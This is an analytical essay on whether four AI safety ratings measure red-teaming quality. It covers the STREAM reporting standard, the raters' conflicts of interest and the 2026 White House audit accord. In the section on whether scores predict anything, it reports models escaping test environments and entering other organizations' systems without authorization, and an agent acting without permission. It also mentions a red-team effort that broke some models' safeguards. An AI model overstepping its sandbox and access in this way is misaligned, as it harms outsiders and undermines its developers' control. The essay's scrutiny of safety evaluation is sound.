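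Wang and colleagues' paper contains a more serious inconsistency. They report the average score for protecting model weights from theft as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data analytics company. In the text, Palantir is one of 11 companies that score 0% on this commitment, but in the detailed table it meets all three indicators. Its overall score is therefore either 37% or 47%.

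SaferAI's errors are smaller. It gives Google DeepMind's governance score as 11% in the summary table and 12% elsewhere, but the difference does not change the order in any of the reweighted rankings. The Future of Life Institute introduces a list of nine companies as "eight companies", which does not affect any grade.

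## Does a high score mean good red teaming?

Two scorers can agree that IBM deserves all five risk points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) without knowing whether IBM tests its models well. Their agreement makes the score more reliable, but a reliable score can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what people think it measures. Nobody appears to have shown that any of the four ratings validly measures the quality of red teaming. A high score is fairly good evidence that a company has published or promised more than its competitors, but much weaker evidence that skilled people tried hard to break the model.

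### Good testing that earns no credit

OpenAI decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has become dangerous, and calls them "indicative thresholds". This is good practice, because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above those results. But according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI's system card for o3 did not say concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion, and neither did Anthropic's card for Claude 4 or Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rater who relies on the o3 card can't credit OpenAI for thresholds the card leaves out.

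The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem in its AI Safety Index (the FLI Index). Companies control what they disclose, so the institute finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It therefore chooses indicators on which it can see meaningful differences from outside. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also uses a survey and investigative journalism to fill gaps, but if a company doesn't answer and journalists find nothing, a developer that ran excellent tests in secret could get the same F as one that ran none.

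Even a careful company has reasons not to publish its test results, because they can expose it to lawsuits and some details could help an attacker. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad results than it would be if publishing carried no risk.

### What IBM's full marks show

IBM disclosed a lot about a modest test. It ran a single benchmark and reported the scores under the name of a small model with eight billion parameters. The five points show that a reader can find out what IBM did and rerun the benchmark, but they aren't evidence that anyone tried hard to break the model the FMTI team assessed.

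Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If IBM's public questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the model could have learned to handle those questions without becoming safer in general. There is no evidence that this happened, but publishing a whole benchmark makes it more likely, and IBM earned the point for reproducibility partly by publishing its prompts.

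IBM has two good defenses. A small model probably knows less that would help a terrorist than a frontier model does, so it may need less testing. IBM is also the only one of the 13 companies whose risk results outsiders can check by downloading the model and running the test questions themselves. The FMTI team can also fairly reply that it set out to measure transparency. Its five risk questions don't separate a hard test from an easy one, so IBM's 100% isn't a grade for safety.

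### Correct numbers can mislead

All four raters depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

Companies in other industries have broken that kind of trust. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before it left the market. For AI, they describe less dramatic problems, such as a developer reporting results only for a model with its safeguards switched on.

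A company can also mislead readers without meaning to. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, exactly the same as its older model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that the new model was no better. But OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, which is much harder:

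| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

The easier format may have hidden a real improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the system card, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the result, as it did for another test in the same card.

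Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores only with those of older Gemini models. The study of the three system cards added scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the virology test. Still, a reader who saw the expert scores would get a very different impression of the danger from one who saw only the comparison with older models.

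Every number in these examples may be correct. OpenAI earned the FMTI point for publishing risk results, and that point doesn't depend on the format of a test. An FLI reviewer could notice such a problem and lower the grade, but only by reading well beyond the institute's summary of the evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman looked for this kind of gap between results and conclusions, but on a separate site that didn't affect AI Lab Watch's scores.

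### Writing for the scorer

Many of IBM's disclosures follow the FMTI team's sample answers, and so does the answer that earned Writer its point for outside risk testing. Wan and colleagues accept that the scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in".

They also think the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency. If so, effort is part of what the index should measure. A company that fills in a form with true facts has still informed the public, even if it borrowed the wording.

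That defense is good for facts such as who tested a model and who paid, but weaker for the quality of testing. An employee can write a better answer in an afternoon, while building a better red team may take months and require experts who are hard to find. A company that wants more points will usually find it easier to improve its answers than its testing.

The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid ranking especially low but have little incentive to rank at the top. Ranking first may therefore depend more on how useful a company finds a high score than on how thoroughly it tests.

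### What STREAM requires, and what the raters leave out

STREAM offers a more detailed yardstick. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 requirements in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat:** what danger the test is about, which results would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer.
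- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are and of what type, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods for getting its best performance.
- **Performance:** representative scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
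- **Baseline:** how human experts did and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A developer can leave sensitive details out of the public document if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body. This would help a company that tests well but can't safely publish everything.

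The table below lists the closest indicator in each of the four ratings, as far as their published criteria show. "Second site" means Stein-Perlman's unscored analysis of system cards.

| STREAM requirement | FMTI | FLI Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger the test is about | List of risks | Evidence sorted by hazard | Promise to work out how harm could occur | Tests for particular dangers |
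| Results that would confirm or rule it out | None | None | Promised thresholds | Second site |
| Sample question | Prompts, under reproducibility | None | None | None |
| Construction and grading | Code, under reproducibility | None | None | None |
| Model version and active safeguards | Results before and after safety training | Part of elicitation | None | Version given to outsiders |
| Elicitation methods | None | Separate indicator | Promised methods | Second site |
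| Number of runs and margin of error | None | None | None | None |
| Human baseline | None | Uplift trials only | None | Second site |
| Link between results and conclusion | None | Part of independent review | None | Second site |

No rater has an indicator for the number of runs or the margin of error, or for the number of attempts, their nearest equivalent in red teaming. FLI's reviewers may consider any of these but don't have to.

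STREAM doesn't solve the problem for red teaming, because its first version excludes both red teaming and human uplift trials. A system card could meet all 28 requirements without mentioning any attempt to get around the model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that many of the same considerations apply to these methods, but a red-team report also needs details that STREAM leaves out, such as the testers' skills and the hours they worked. None of the four ratings has an indicator for what the testers did not try.

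### How three system cards did

The study of the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest test of STREAM on real documents. Some of the 28 requirements are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the study's total is 23. Of these:

- at least one card fully met 8 for at least one evaluation;
- the best any card did on another 8 was to meet them partly;
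- no card met the remaining 7, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

Individual evaluations scored lower than that combined best. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 requirements that applied to one laboratory benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google at most 5 of 19.

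Anthropic's card included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, a reader can't tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or plan the steps of making a weapon. The study recommends publishing one question, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Publishing one question is much less likely to contaminate future training data than publishing the whole test, so it would avoid most of the problem with IBM's approach.

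These results offer some support for the FMTI, which also put Google well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on risk disclosure for the same three models. The companies published their cards before STREAM existed, so they can't have written them to satisfy it. But with only three companies, a random ranking would put Google last a third of the time. Both scores also measure reporting, so their agreement can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic ran better tests.

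The study has limits. All three authors helped write STREAM, and they deliberately chose comparatively detailed cards, so the average card was probably worse. Two people graded most evaluations separately, but only one did the first assessment of Google's. The group then settled disagreements, a few by majority vote, and let the companies object. The authors have the impression that system cards have become more detailed over time, but the study covered no models from 2026.

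### Conflicts of interest

The raters have declared several interests that could affect their scores.

Kevin Klyman, a main contributor to the 2025 FMTI, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finished all the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. These safeguards are sensible, though Bommasani was not an outsider because he also helped lead the index. Google earned only one of the five risk points, which does not suggest favoritism.

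The Future of Life Institute has strong views on AI policy. In its July 2026 report, it argues that companies should honor their promises to pause development, even if their competitors don't. One of the report's Information Sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that opposes such a ban can lose credit for Information Sharing even if it is completely open about its tests.

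Some of the institute's reviewers are also campaigners or have ties to organizations in the field. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated a public statement on AI risk and was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests count as evidence under the index's external testing indicator. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't define a conflict in its description of the panel. It keeps individual grades confidential, which may protect reviewers from pressure but prevents outsiders from checking whether any reviewer's grades reflect their politics.

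Caring about AI risk is different from having money at stake, and a campaigner can still judge a virology test fairly. Reviewers criticized OpenAI's shifting positions on AI laws, yet OpenAI came first in Risk Assessment, which is some evidence that dislike of a company's politics didn't drive the grades in that domain.

SaferAI's most direct conflict of interest is its work on G42's framework. Stein-Perlman had no funding for AI Lab Watch when he launched it, so he had no sponsor to please. The FLI report describes the institute as an independent nonprofit and names no donors in its explanation of how the index was produced.

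STREAM has industry ties too. Its authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, which test models for developers, and people at AI companies advised on it. These contributors know what a useful report contains, but they may be reluctant to demand details that testers or developers would find hard to provide.

### Do the scores predict anything?

No published study appears to have checked whether a high score on any of the four ratings predicts fewer incidents or better results in outside tests. The available evidence allows only rough comparisons.

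The most favorable one uses FAR.AI's July 2026 attempt to break the safeguards of four models. The most relevant earlier scores had all put Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards held, ahead of Google and xAI, whose safeguards did not:

| Company | FMTI, risks, 2025 | FLI Index, Risk Assessment, December 2025 | SaferAI, overall, 2026 | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment, July 2025 | FAR.AI's result, July 2026 |
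|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | B | 34% | 44% | Held |
| OpenAI | 60% | B | 33% | 32% | Held |
| Google | 20% | C+ | 20% | 29% | Broken |
| xAI | 0% | D | 16% | 1% | Broken |

This evidence is encouraging but weak. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so a random ranking would put the right two on top one time in six. Four ratings that agree aren't four times as convincing as one, because the raters aren't fully independent. FAR.AI tested safeguards, whereas the scores mostly cover how companies look for dangers or what they promise. A company with a large safety team may also write better documents and build better filters without its red teaming causing either.

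By July 2026, the FLI panel had given Google the same C+ for Risk Assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. These equal grades did not mean the companies' safeguards were equally strong, but the grade isn't meant to measure that.

Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the highest scores for testing in all four ratings, but both have had incidents with their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. Alibaba Cloud, which has an F for Risk Assessment, had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, though FLI's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

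A company that runs many hacking tests has more chances for one to go wrong, and a company that investigates and reports its mistakes will look worse than one that does neither. Disclosed incidents therefore don't show that high scores lead to more incidents. Counting them has the same flaw as scoring disclosed tests, because both depend on what companies choose to report.

But the incidents expose a gap in the ratings. The FLI Index's six Risk Assessment indicators and the FMTI's five risk questions don't cover whether a company kept its tests from harming outsiders. A test that breaks into a stranger's computer has failed in an important way, even if the developer learns a lot from it and publishes every detail. In 2026, the FLI Index added an indicator for major safety incidents, but it counts toward Current Harms instead of Risk Assessment.

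### Will the new external audits check testing claims?

Unlike the raters, an outside auditor with access to test logs could, in principle, count the attempts, confirm which version of the model the testers used, and compare the results with the system card.

Six companies have agreed to hire such auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on September 29, 2026. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight:

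1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

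None of these layers expressly requires the auditor to check what a company has published about its red teaming. An auditor could count dangerous-capability tests among the controls and examine them closely, or could confirm only that the company has a procedure for red teaming every model and that staff followed it, without reading any exchanges between testers and models. The reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

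The rules for auditors also lack detail. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She is particularly concerned about narrow audits, because customers may take a favorable report on a few controls as approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and state what they left out.

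Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, so she would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her argument is still sound, and it applies to red teaming as much as to audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor similarly argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Even a well-qualified auditor may struggle with the technical side. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. One response, described by Desai, is a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This service comes closer to checking a red team's findings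 than an audit of procedures alone would, but the accord doesn't require it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. They may therefore choose an auditor before they have settled what the auditor should measure them against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the next editions of the ratings may be able to report that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.
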